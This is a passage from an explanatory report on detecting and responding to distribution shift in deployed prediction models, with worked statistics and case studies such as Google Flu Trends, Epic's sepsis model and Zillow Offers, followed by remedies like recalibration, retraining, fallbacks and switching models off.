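Testing each input separately can miss a change in how inputs combine. Borrowers' ages and incomes might each have the same distribution as before, even though the high incomes now belong to younger borrowers. A domain classifier, which is a second model trained to tell old cases from new ones, can detect this change. If it does better than guessing on cases left out of its training, the two groups differ.

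*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these and other tests on images with artificial shifts. The most successful approach ran the images through an already trained classifier and applied two-sample tests to its outputs. Comparing a few outputs is easier than comparing thousands of pixels, but it misses any shift that leaves the outputs unchanged.

### Harmful shifts without alarms, and alarms without harm

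The PSI also cannot detect pure concept drift, a limitation described earlier. If each of the four bins still holds 25% of borrowers but the default rate in every bin doubles, the PSI is zero.

A monitor can also miss a harmful change in the inputs. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. A detector that examined one input at a time did not flag the change in age, although the noise increased the model's false positives. They also tested TreeSHAP, a method that calculates how much each input contributes to a prediction. The ranking of inputs by contribution could stay stable while the model's performance deteriorated, so monitoring such explanations may also give false reassurance.

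Conversely, a large shift in the inputs may do no harm. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) contrast two faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. A whole group of columns may go missing with little effect if the model hardly uses them, while a short delay in updating one important column may substantially reduce accuracy. Citing earlier studies of working systems, they report that drift measures correlate weakly with loss of performance. They did not measure this correlation themselves, but a weak correlation is consistent with the income dataset described earlier, where every batch set off alarms while accuracy rose.

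Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a few labels to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The operator takes the cases that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, obtains their true outcomes and compares them with the model's predictions. Many errors would suggest that the shift is harmful, but these are the most unusual cases, so their error rate may be well above the rate for all current cases.

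### Estimating performance from the model's outputs

Under label shift, an operator can estimate the new prevalence from the share of cases that the model flags. The model in the first section's example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the prevalence is π, the share it flags is

q = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (q − 0.1)/0.7.

Since alerts fell from 17% to 11.4% of cases, the prevalence must have fallen from 10% to 2%. The operator can then calculate, without waiting for labels, that the PPV is now 14% (sensitivity of 0.8 × prevalence of 2% / alert rate of 11.4%).

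Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of outcomes. They use the confusion matrix C, which records how often the model assigns cases of each true outcome to each predicted outcome. If μ lists the shares of current predictions and π lists the unknown shares of true outcomes, then

μ = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹μ.

In their example, a model trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia flags 0.1% of patients for several months and then 5% in January. They suspect the true rate is above 5%, because the model learned that pneumonia was rare. If the model catches half of all pneumonia cases, for instance, the same calculation puts the January rate at about 10%.

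The method does not need calibrated probabilities, but it has three conditions: cases with a given outcome must look the same as before, the training data must include every outcome that now occurs, and C must be invertible. C is not invertible if the model's predictions do not distinguish between two outcomes. The first condition is the hardest to check. An analyst using the method would have attributed the whole rise in sepsis alerts in spring 2020 to more sepsis, even if some of it came from COVID-19 patients who resembled sepsis patients.

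*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) adds that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors in it. When the outcome is rare, an error of one percentage point in the specificity can change the estimated prevalence several-fold. In the example, the estimate would be 3.4% if the specificity were 91% instead of 90%, and 0.6% if it were 89%.

Another method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. For a yes-or-no prediction with a threshold of 50%, the estimate is

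(1/n) Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ).

Four cases with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 30% and 5% have confidences of 90%, 80%, 70% and 95%, which average to an estimated accuracy of 84%. Zafar and colleagues say this works if the sample is large enough and the probabilities are well calibrated. They must be calibrated on current cases, and the experiments described earlier show how often a shift makes models overconfident. In the forbearance example, a model that had learned a default rate of 2% for borrowers with spotless records would predict that all of them would repay, with an estimated accuracy of 98%. After the true default rate rose to 4.7%, its accuracy would fall to 95.3%, but the estimate would stay at 98%.

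Accuracy estimated from a model's predicted risks may be wrong even if the model was calibrated on average and the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Suppose a model assigns a 20% risk to everyone in two equally large groups, whose true risks are 10% and 30%, so that it is calibrated on average. If only the second group remains, the model still assigns 20%, so its estimated accuracy stays at 80% while its true accuracy falls to 70%.

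Operators can also estimate performance by adjusting old labelled cases to resemble current ones, but the right adjustment depends on the cause of the shift. Leest and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Customers may seem less active because they listen less, or because a fault in joining two data tables has replaced their activity with zeros. The inputs can look the same in both situations, but only a real drop in listening makes customers more likely to leave.

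Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases whose inputs have become more common. If low activity is now twice as common, each old user with low activity counts twice. This assumes that users with a given level of recorded activity are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport instead matches current cases with old ones and applies the old labels to them, which assumes that only the recorded inputs have changed. The table shows the average error of each method's estimate of the model's F1 score.

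| Cause of the lower activity | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users really listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the users' activity is set to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only when its assumption about the cause is right. When both causes are present, each estimates the F1 score less accurately than assuming it has not changed. Leest and colleagues therefore propose recording faults as the software prepares the inputs, then reproducing both the faults and the population change on old labelled data. In their tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. An operator still has to detect the faults before reproducing them.

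### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, needs some labels but supplements them with the output of a second model. At each step, the operator obtains the true labels of a few randomly chosen cases. The second model, or helper, supplies labels for these cases and for a larger unlabelled group. The operator then calculates

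estimated error = B + η · (A − C),

where B is the deployed model's true error rate on the labelled cases, and C is its error rate on the same cases according to the helper's labels. A is its error rate on the unlabelled cases, also according to the helper. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the helper.

Suppose the true error on 100 labelled cases is 13%, while the helper's labels imply 9% on those cases and 8% on 1,500 unlabelled ones. With η equal to 1, the estimate is

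13% + (8% − 9%) = 12%.

Judging by the 9%, the 100 labelled cases were probably slightly harder than average, so the method lowers the estimate. The helper's labels are clearly too lenient, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because both groups are random samples from the same period. A and C are therefore equal on average, and the correction averages zero. A poor helper does add noise, which the method can limit by using the results of earlier steps to choose a smaller η.

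The operator then averages the estimates from all steps since launch and computes a lower bound L(t) that holds at every step. As in the test that uses labels alone, the operator compares L(t) with the upper bound U from before launch. The chance of ever raising an alarm while the average error stays within the tolerated limit is at most δ, the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step and set δ to 25%. The table gives the approximate step of each event.

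| Test | True average error exceeds the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model given harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The helper cut the delay between crossing the limit and the alarm by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. The gain was modest, since the operator still had to label 160 and 220 more cases, respectively, before the alarm. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm in the image test. In the language model test, the average time to an alarm ranged from step 509 with the weakest helper to step 450 with the strongest.

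Zhang and colleagues call the guarantee assumption-free because it holds regardless of the helper's accuracy or the kind of shift, but it still requires labels for a random sample of current cases. A hospital can get these by asking a specialist to review a few X-rays each day. A lender has no labels for its current loans, and a fraud team has none for blocked payments, so the method's results would apply only to old loans or an unrepresentative set of payments.

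Averaging over all past steps also slows the response to a sudden failure. Suppose a model's error is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20%, and the operator tolerates an average of 13%. The average would take about 430 more steps to pass 13%, even if the operator could measure it perfectly.

### Tests on hospital records and retinal images

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used hospital records to examine how a label-free monitor might perform on real shifts. The records covered 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared the model's outputs between groups of patients using maximum mean discrepancy, a two-sample test based on how similar cases are within and between groups.

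The monitor detected differences between academic and community hospitals, and between patients admitted from nursing homes or acute care centres and other patients. At one hospital, it also detected changes in how often staff ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12 after these changes, so the alarms were useful. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The model had 91 inputs, so the new test may have had little influence on its outputs.

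The team detected no shift when it compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier years. When it used 14-day windows, it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. A longer window contains more cases, which makes a lasting shift easier to detect, but it can dilute a short one.

Subasri and colleagues also report that updating the model after alarms raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. This is hard to believe, because an AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Elsewhere in the study, the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main disease groups. The figure may be an error and is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

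In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated shifts using 130,486 images of the retina. Their model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It caught between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity. The model could therefore catch a smaller share of these cases if a clinic's mix of patients changed, even if every new image resembled some of the old ones. Searching for unusual individual images would miss this change, so the team compared groups of images.

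A domain classifier worked best overall. The table shows its results when the final test used 500 images from each group, next to the retinopathy model's sensitivity for the patients concerned.

| Shift | Images needed to train the domain classifier | Shifts detected | Retinopathy model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients with other diseases | 500 | 100% | 82%, compared with 58% for patients without them |
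| Change in image quality | 500 | 100% | 66% to 67% at every quality level |
| Change in the patients' sex | 30,000 | 79% | 66% for both sexes |

A clinic that takes 20 images a day could detect the shifts in image quality and in patients' other diseases in 50 days, but would need about four years to detect the shift in sex. This delay would do little harm, because the model's sensitivity was the same for both sexes. The easily detected shifts were not clearly harmful either. Sensitivity hardly varied with image quality and was higher for patients with other diseases, though the model was less accurate at assigning their exact grade. The domain classifier detects visible differences between images, which may have little to do with how well the retinopathy model works.

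### False alarms and the cost of checking them

A monitor has a positive predictive value, just as a sepsis alert does. Suppose a harmful shift is present in 2% of weeks, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of the others. The share of alarms that are correct is

0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%.

Nearly three out of four alarms would be false, and staff who investigate several for nothing may start to ignore them. The 5% false alarm rate assumes a population that has not changed. Real populations change constantly, so a sensitive monitor will also raise alarms about real but harmless shifts. With 10,000 cases and four bins, a PSI just above 0.0008 is statistically significant at the 5% level, even though it is less than a hundredth of Lewis's lower threshold.

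Zafar and colleagues recommend running several monitors and auditing the model if any of them raises an alarm. This catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. Four independent monitors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 19% of checks.

An operator can make a false alarm less disruptive by labeling a small set of cases before retraining the model or switching it off. About 200 randomly chosen cases from each period are enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. Detecting smaller increases still requires the thousands of labels calculated earlier.

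There is little evidence on how monitors perform in daily use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of the 78 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in a live system.

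## Who noticed the failures, and how

Software built to detect drift found only one of the failures in this table, the one involving a new laboratory test kit at Clalit Health Services in Israel. People found the others through complaints, published statistics, performance figures, financial losses or research on old records. Detection took from a few weeks to almost five years.

| Case | Errors began | First known notice | Who noticed | Signal | Delay |
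|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends, too low | April 2009 | By September 2009 | Google | CDC figures | At most 5 months |
| Google Flu Trends, too high | August 2011 | January 2013 | A graduate student | CDC figures | 17 months |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Release in 2018 | 2021 | University of Michigan researchers | Hospital records | About 3 years |
| Sepsis alerts at Michigan | Spring 2020 | April 2020 | Nurses | Too many alerts | At most 4 weeks |
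| Cancer mortality model, Pennsylvania | Spring 2020 | By 2022 | The health system, in a routine check | More deaths among patients not flagged | Up to about 2 years |
| Veterans' risk score | Winter 2019–20 | 2023 to 2025 | Researchers | Old records | 3 to 5 years |
| Clalit's hospitalization model | March 2023 | Mid-2023 | A drift monitor | Shifted test results | About 3 months |
| Instacart's item availability | March 2020 | Spring 2020 | Engineers | Falling performance metric | Weeks |
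| Zillow Offers | Summer 2021 | November 2021 | Zillow | Homes worth less than it had paid | Up to 5 months |
| Stripe's fraud model | First model's launch | A year later | Engineers | Poor results from a retrained model | About 1 year |
| Student loans in credit files | March 2020 | January 2025 | Lenders and credit bureaus | Late payments reported again | Almost 5 years |

Staff may have known about some of these failures before the first notice on record. Investors claim, for example, that Zillow employees repeatedly warned that the company was paying too much. For the hospital models, the recorded date is often when a paper was published, which can be long after the discovery. The starting dates also mark different kinds of events. The Epic model's problems date from its release, because they came mostly from how Epic had defined and timed sepsis. Lenders knew from the start that relief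 programs hid missed student loan payments, but they didn't know which borrowers would otherwise have fallen behind.

### A gap in public view

By January 2013, Google's estimates had been too high for almost a year and a half. On 9 January, *Google Flu Trends Says We're Having the Worst Season on Record* (Oremus, 2013) contrasted Google's signs of a possible record outbreak with the CDC's description of the season as "moderately severe". The headline presented Google's estimate as news about the flu. Six days later, WBUR's *More On Google Flu Trends* (2013) featured Keith Winstein, a computer science graduate student at MIT, who thought the gap might be a warning about relying on such models when accuracy matters.

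In *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, Winstein (2013) plotted Google's estimates from 2009 onward against the CDC's figures. For the week ending 19 January 2013, the two differed by 6.3 percentage points. Later figures put the gap at 6.0 points, probably because the CDC revised its first release. Butler reported the error in *Nature* in February, and a reader commenting under the article credited Winstein with drawing attention to it first.

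Winstein took all his data from public websites, so anyone could have drawn a similar chart a year earlier. Lyn Finelli, who ran the CDC's flu surveillance, told Butler that she looked at Google Flu Trends all the time. Google also reviewed the service after each season, and those reviews had not raised concern.

The service's reputation probably delayed the discovery of its errors. Even in February 2013, Butler wrote that it had "continued to perform remarkably well" before that winter, despite the long run of high estimates. The experts Butler interviewed expected the service to recover quickly. Another reader suggested that the CDC's figures might be wrong, because people who could not afford a doctor could still search for remedies. Searches might therefore be a better measure of illness, but the model's estimates were still wrong, because Google had built it to estimate the CDC's figure.

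### Excess alerts and missing alerts

The nurses at Michigan noticed the problem much faster than the flu researchers did. Across the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the daily number of alerts first rose above its earlier range in the third week after the first COVID-19 case. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. If its alerts followed the same pattern, staff complained and the hospital acted within about two weeks of the rise.

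The nurses noticed the extra work without needing to know how many alerts were wrong. Extra work may not lead to complaints everywhere. Wong and colleagues describe a pause at only one of the four health systems and do not say whether nurses at the others complained.

Pennsylvania's doctors had no comparable signal, because their model's main fault was that it prompted them too rarely. Suppose a doctor there saw 20 patients a week. The model would have flagged about seven of them before the pandemic, and between five and six in late 2020. The weekly number would vary by about two by chance alone, so the doctor could easily mistake the drop for normal variation. Patients could not complain either, because they did not know the model should have prompted a conversation.

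Someone who counted flagged visits across the health system could have seen the drop in prompts within a month. The study covered about 9,900 visits a month. The model would have flagged about 3,435 of them at the old rate and about 2,790 at the new rate. Chance would typically move the number flagged by only about 50, or somewhat more because the same patients come back. The person counting would still have had to wait up to 180 days for the outcomes to learn whether the model was missing patients or the patients were healthier.

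Incidents at companies show a similar difference. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held focus groups with 37 people who build, run or oversee models in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. At a financial technology company, a configuration change increased false positives, which alerted staff, but they needed two weeks to trace the cause. At an e-commerce company, a faulty filter removed a quarter of the data, and staff noticed only after a few months. These were engineering faults rather than changes in the outside world, but they reached the models in much the same way, as altered data.

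People usually report excess alerts and overlook missing ones, but there are exceptions in both directions. In spring 2009, Google's estimates were far too low, which is equivalent to missing alerts, and Google replaced the model within five months. It took much longer to correct the later overestimates. Comparing the estimates with the CDC's published figures would reveal errors in either direction, and a pandemic gave Google a reason to make that comparison.

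The veterans' risk score produced about 18,300 additional false positives, and there is no record of complaints. The score always flags about a tenth of veterans, so the list that staff worked from did not get longer. About 82 of every 100 veterans on the list used to go the next 90 days without being hospitalized or dying, and that number later rose to about 86. A nurse calling people on the list would hardly notice the change. Kolla and colleagues began their analysis in January 2023, almost three years after the first outcomes that showed the decline, and published it in August 2025. People therefore seem to report false alerts when the alerts add to their work, and a model that gets worse without issuing more alerts can go unnoticed.

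### What outsiders could check

Winstein could test Google's model because its estimates and the CDC figures were both public. Epic's scores and patients' outcomes were not public, but researchers at Michigan still found the model's weaknesses. They worked at a hospital that used Epic's software, so they had both the scores and the medical records. To test a model, an outsider needs its predictions and the outcomes for the same cases, but these don't have to be public.

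An outsider who wants to check a bank's credit model usually has neither the scores nor the repayment records. Researchers without access to such data have to test something else, as a team from STAT and MIT did when it built its own sepsis models. Investors learned of Zillow's losses when the company announced them.

Outsiders can find errors in a proprietary model without seeing its formula, but explaining those errors is harder. Michigan's researchers could compare Epic's scores with diagnoses without knowing the model's weights, and Winstein did not need Google's search terms. The Michigan researchers had to choose a definition of sepsis, however, which allowed Epic to dispute their result.

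Independent testing can also take years when a hospital has the data. Such prediction tools "are commonly implemented by health systems without internal validation", according to the 2026 study of Epic's second version by Wong and colleagues. Epic released that version in 2022, after the criticism of the first. By summer 2025, when the team analysed its data, hundreds of hospitals were using it, but nobody had published an independent test across several health systems. The team got Epic's own accuracy figures from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company in February 2025. Those figures, AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were close to the independent results of 0.82 to 0.92, but a hospital that bought the model in 2022 could not have known that.

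The 2021 study of version 1 had more influence than one hospital's internal check would have. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* used it to argue that hospitals need guidance on introducing and monitoring such software. But many organizations kept version 1 even after the study published its failure.

### Money as a warning

Financial losses came late at Zillow because the company had to own homes before it could lose money on them. It already owned thousands when it announced the write-down in November. Lenders wait longer, until borrowers default. A lender records the default and the loss at almost the same time, so it can't detect a failing model any sooner from its accounts than from its default data.

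Instacart's engineers reacted sooner because they tracked how many items shoppers found, a figure that changes before customers leave or profits fall. An engineer in Leest and colleagues' focus groups also wanted to use technical measures to detect faults before they showed up in business figures.

It is also hard to trace a loss to a model because, as another participant said, so much happens between a change in a model and a change in business results. Teams change their software, customers change their habits, and the effect of any one model is often small. Even with Zillow's enormous loss, investors and the company still disagree about whether the forecasts or the managers' decisions caused it.

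Still, Zillow's five months were short compared with the three years or more for the Epic model and the veterans' score. Companies have to count their financial losses, but the harm from a missed conversation about end-of-life care doesn't appear in any accounts. Financial losses reveal a failure more slowly than a good performance metric does, but relying on them may be faster than waiting for a researcher to take an interest.

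### How often anyone checks

A routine check by the health system uncovered Pennsylvania's problem, according to KFF Health News. The article gives no date for the check. The peer-reviewed study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer*, appeared in November 2022. A routine check can find a failure only once the next check is due and the outcomes have arrived.

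Ravi Parikh, who led that study, told KFF Health News that many institutions do not routinely monitor their models' performance. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, went further and said he did not believe a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. That was an opinion, not a count, and Michigan's study of version 1 is evidence that at least one could. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, said doctors have no standard for evaluating or monitoring a deployed model.

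The time audits take is part of the reason. KFF Health News reports that a Stanford audit of two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. At that rate, a hospital with 50 models would need about 2,900 hours to audit each one once, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. The delay may be the greater problem, because the surge in sepsis alerts at Michigan began and led to a pause within four weeks.

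In the 2025 focus groups, Leest and colleagues held seven sessions of about an hour at six organisations and asked participants to describe real incidents. The table shows the number of sessions in which participants reported each practice.

| Practice | Sessions (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Track the model's predictions | 6 |
| Track the inputs as the model receives them | 5 |
| Track the decisions made from the predictions | 4 |
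| Track outcomes such as sales or prevented losses | 4 |
| Compute accuracy when outcomes are available | 3 |
| Keep a map of how data flows into the model | 2 |
| Check automatically that values are plausible | 2 |
| Rely on people's informal judgment of whether outputs are right | 5 |

Twice as many groups tracked their model's predictions as measured its accuracy. Most teams could therefore see that the model's output had changed, but fewer could tell whether it had become worse. Leest and colleagues rated monitoring as early-stage in four of the seven sessions and advanced in one. None of the participants used the more elaborate methods that researchers have proposed for recording outside events and linking them to changes in the data.

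Seven sessions are too few to estimate how common any practice is. Leest and colleagues invited people involved in monitoring, so organisations that do none are probably missing, and they relied on participants' accounts without inspecting alert settings or incident records. They also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only ones they had built themselves. That figure groups respondents who had no tools with those whose own tools may work well.

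### Whose job it is to notice

Several teams often share responsibility for one model. In the focus groups, data engineers usually tested the stored data, machine-learning teams watched the predictions, and business staff often set the rules that turned predictions into decisions. Participants in four of the seven sessions described gaps between these areas. A team might see predictions shift without knowing whether another team's data had caused it, or see a fault in the data without knowing whether it affected any decisions. Naveed and colleagues found that none of the 94 sources they reviewed described monitoring of an entire system, from raw data to the final decision. They conclude that monitoring depends on clearly assigned responsibility and an organisation's ability to act, as well as good detection.

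Michigan had assigned that responsibility to its Clinical Intelligence Committee, which could receive the nurses' reports and switch off the alerts. Karandeep Singh headed the committee, according to the University of Michigan. Elsewhere, reporting was less formal. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," an e-commerce employee told Leest and colleagues, and participants in two other sessions relied on similar contacts, including angry phone calls. A colleague who knows the business may recognise an absurd output that no statistical test would flag, but only if they happen to see it. A bank team wanted feedback from customers, but its product had no place for them to give it.

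Even staff who watch the right figures may not react to a change. A participant from financial technology said the difficulty was that measures rise and fall naturally. Analysts often supplied the reason for a change, such as a marketing campaign or a supply problem, but most teams did not record it in a form the monitoring software could use. Staff can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In some sessions, data scientists considered a model correct if its predictions matched the true frequency of the outcome, while managers expected it to trigger a steady number of actions. A model cannot do both when the outcome becomes rarer.

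### Failures that nobody noticed

The table at the start of this section lists only failures that someone noticed and described publicly. It can't show how often deployed models fail, because nobody knows how many other failures occurred or how many models were in use.

The record of noticed failures can also misrepresent which kinds are common. Suppose ten models begin to issue too many alerts and 20 begin to issue too few. If staff notice 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the record will contain eight cases of excess alerts and two of missing ones. Excess alerts would then seem four times as common as missing ones, although they are half as common.

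The typical delay across all failures is also probably longer than in the listed cases, because a failure that began in 2020 and that nobody has noticed yet has no delay to enter in the table. Short failures may also be missing. Pennsylvania's model partly recovered as patients returned to their clinics, and if it had recovered fully within a few months, a yearly check might have found nothing wrong. Hospitals with research departments are more likely to publish what they find, and companies have little reason to publish failures that they fixed quietly.

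Surveying organisations does not solve the problem, because they can report only what they have noticed. This applies to the Bank of England's 2020 survey, in which about 35% of the British banks said that their models performed worse. Estimating a failure rate would require auditing a random sample of deployed models, including those that nobody suspects. At Stanford's pace, auditing 100 models would take almost 6,000 hours, and the auditors would first need a list of models to choose from and permission to examine each one.

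## Recalibrating, retraining, falling back and switching off

Michigan paused its sepsis alerts when its nurses complained, and Instacart retrained on newer data when its metric fell. Recalibration is a smaller repair that corrects a model's probabilities without changing its formula. An organisation can also keep a simple substitute ready to fall back on. The right choice depends on what has changed and how many recent labels the organisation has.

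### Correcting the probabilities

Recalibration passes each probability p through a second, very short formula:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p),

where the logit is again the logarithm of the odds. Developers fit the intercept a and the slope b to recent labelled cases. The simplest version keeps b at 1 and changes only a.

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, but only 5% of them have the outcome. The log odds should be −2.944 instead of −2.197, so the correction a is the difference, −0.747. Adding a to every patient's log odds multiplies their odds by 0.47. A stated risk of 10% becomes 5%, 40% becomes 24%, and 2% becomes about 1%.

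Adjusting the intercept alone is enough if the model overstates everyone's odds by the same factor. But if only 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome, an intercept adjustment that lowers their estimate to 24% still leaves it too high. Fitting both the intercept and the slope gives a = −1.03 and b = 0.87, which turns 10% into 5% and 40% into 20%. A slope below 1 narrows the gaps between estimates, so it suits a model whose estimates are too extreme.

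Neither correction changes the ranking as long as b is positive, because a patient with a higher p also gets a higher p′. The AUC therefore stays the same. The corrections can still change decisions based on a fixed threshold. If the hospital alerts doctors at 8%, patients whose estimate falls from 10% to 5% no longer trigger an alert. But a score that always flags the top tenth, like the veterans' score, would flag the same people as before.

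Recalibration also can't separate two patients with the same estimate, and it moves everyone's odds together. At Pennsylvania, cancer patients without recent laboratory tests had an average estimated risk of 1.5% in late 2020, though some may have been seriously ill. Raising 1.5% to the 10% threshold means multiplying the odds by 7.3. The same factor would raise a tested patient from 5% to 28%, so doctors would get many prompts about patients whose original estimates may have been right.

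Recalibration needs few labels because it estimates only one or two numbers. Even so, if 50 of 1,000 recent patients have the outcome, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%.

### Fifteen studies of clinical models

In *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021) screened 4,457 publications for attempts to protect clinical models against changes over time and found only 15 that qualified. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that measured it, but discrimination got worse in only three of the 12 that measured it.

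The kind of shift probably explains much of this difference. Eight studies reported a change in how often the outcome occurred, and only two reported a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. When an outcome becomes rarer, the correct probability falls for every patient, but the ranking of patients by risk can stay the same.

Seven studies tried recalibration, which improved calibration in all of them but often did not improve discrimination. Twelve studies refitted the model, which improved calibration in five of them, though often by no more than recalibration did. An organisation whose only problem is calibration may therefore gain little from the extra work of refitting.

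The review's evidence is narrow. All three studies in which discrimination fell used records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, where a change of diagnosis codes also ruined one of the sepsis models that STAT and MIT tested. Thirteen of the 15 studies used logistic regression, and only one used boosted trees, the type of model in Epic's version 2. The review is good evidence that logistic models drift out of calibration, but much weaker evidence of how newer types of model perform over time.

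### Choosing the data for retraining

Retraining estimates all the weights again, so it can repair a ranking that recalibration would leave unchanged. Developers first have to decide how far back the new training data should go, and two studies in the review favor different choices. Nestor and colleagues found that refitting on the previous year's data protected a model's discrimination when a hospital changed its records software. Adam and colleagues simulated a model whose errors influenced later labels and found that refitting on all past data worked better. Old records describe a system that no longer exists after a lasting change in record-keeping, but they are cleaner than new ones when a model's own mistakes contaminate the newest labels.

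A temporary change creates a different problem. Suppose an outcome rate drops from 10% to 5% for six months and then returns to 10%, and developers refit the model every month. The table gives the average rate that each of three versions of the model would learn.

| Months since the drop began | Actual rate | Latest 6 months of data | Latest 24 months of data | 6 months of data, with labels a year late |
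|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 5% | 8.75% | 10% |
| 12 | 10% | 10% | 8.75% | 10% |
| 18 | 10% | 10% | 8.75% | 5% |

With immediate labels, the model with the short window recovers within six months, while the one with the long window is still slightly off a year after the drop ended. The short window is the most dangerous choice when labels arrive a year late, because the model misses the drop while it lasts and then predicts the lower level a year after the drop has ended. A lender that refitted its model only on loans from the relief period would have this problem.

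Short windows also contain few outcomes. A lender that makes 500 loans a month, of which 5% default, gets 150 defaults in six months. That is enough to adjust an intercept, but refitting a formula with 30 weights would leave only five defaults per weight, so chance would strongly affect some of the weights.

Davis and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing among these repairs. It compares leaving the model alone, recalibrating it and refitting it, then selects the simplest option that performs about as well as the more complex ones. It selected larger changes when calibration had deteriorated more and when more recent data were available.

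Some faults require repairing the inputs instead. After the records software in Boston changed, clinicians manually grouped fields that recorded the same thing under different names, which reduced the loss of discrimination. Automatically mapping the fields to a standard medical vocabulary did not reduce it.

Updating can also fail. In the malware tests by Kamol and colleagues, one method that learned from new labels every month was less accurate than a different classifier that got no updates. An operator should test the old and new versions on recent cases that neither has seen. The new version also needs its own alert threshold, because the same score may now mean a different risk.

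### Falling back on something simpler

A fallback is a simpler method that can take over the same day. For a forecast, the obvious choice is to repeat a recent value. In the 2021 electricity competition, such a rule was more accurate than the linear regression and the generalized additive model that kept their pre-2020 formulas.

The operator has to run the rule alongside the model and record the errors of both to know when to switch. A few days of results are a poor basis for the decision, as the competition's winners found when they changed methods by hand. The operator can also combine the model with the fallback instead of discarding it, since flu forecasts worked best when they combined search data with CDC figures.

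A fallback is useless if it depends on whatever has failed. A lender that replaces its model for predicting loan defaults with a simple credit score cut-off gains nothing if forbearance has distorted the score. It also can't reuse a recent default rate if the newest one is a year old. It can instead keep the model and adjust its output manually, which is called an overlay. If a model fitted to relief-era loans predicts a default rate of 2% and analysts expect 5%, the overlay adds three percentage points. The accuracy of the adjusted prediction then depends on the analysts' judgment.

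### Switching a model off

Someone must have the authority to switch a model off, as Michigan's committee did. A hospital could also write down a trigger in advance, such as a doubling of the share of patients with an alert. Across the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, that share passed double its earlier level in the fourth week after the first COVID-19 case. Michigan paused its alerts at about the same point, so this trigger would not have stopped them sooner, but it would not have relied on nurses to complain.

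Doctors can still diagnose sepsis without alerts. At Michigan before the pandemic, one in every 38 stays with an alert involved an untreated sepsis case, which gives a rough idea of how many useful warnings doctors would have lost during a pause. A fraud filter that blocks payments is harder to switch off, because the company must then approve every payment or find staff to review the suspicious ones.

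Staff also need to know that the tool is off, because a nurse used to alerts may take their absence as a sign that a patient is at low risk. Handing work back to people at the moment of failure is also risky, as the Air France accident showed, so staff should practise working without the tool before it fails.

While the alerts are off, the software can keep computing scores that nobody sees. These scores cannot influence treatment, so the hospital can compare them with outcomes that the model did not alter, then decide whether to turn the alerts back on.

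### US rules for medical devices

The FDA reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies sell them, and a company that later retrains its model may need a new review. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan in which the company lists the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects it expects. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the device must remain safe and effective, and that the FDA's recommendations are nonbinding.

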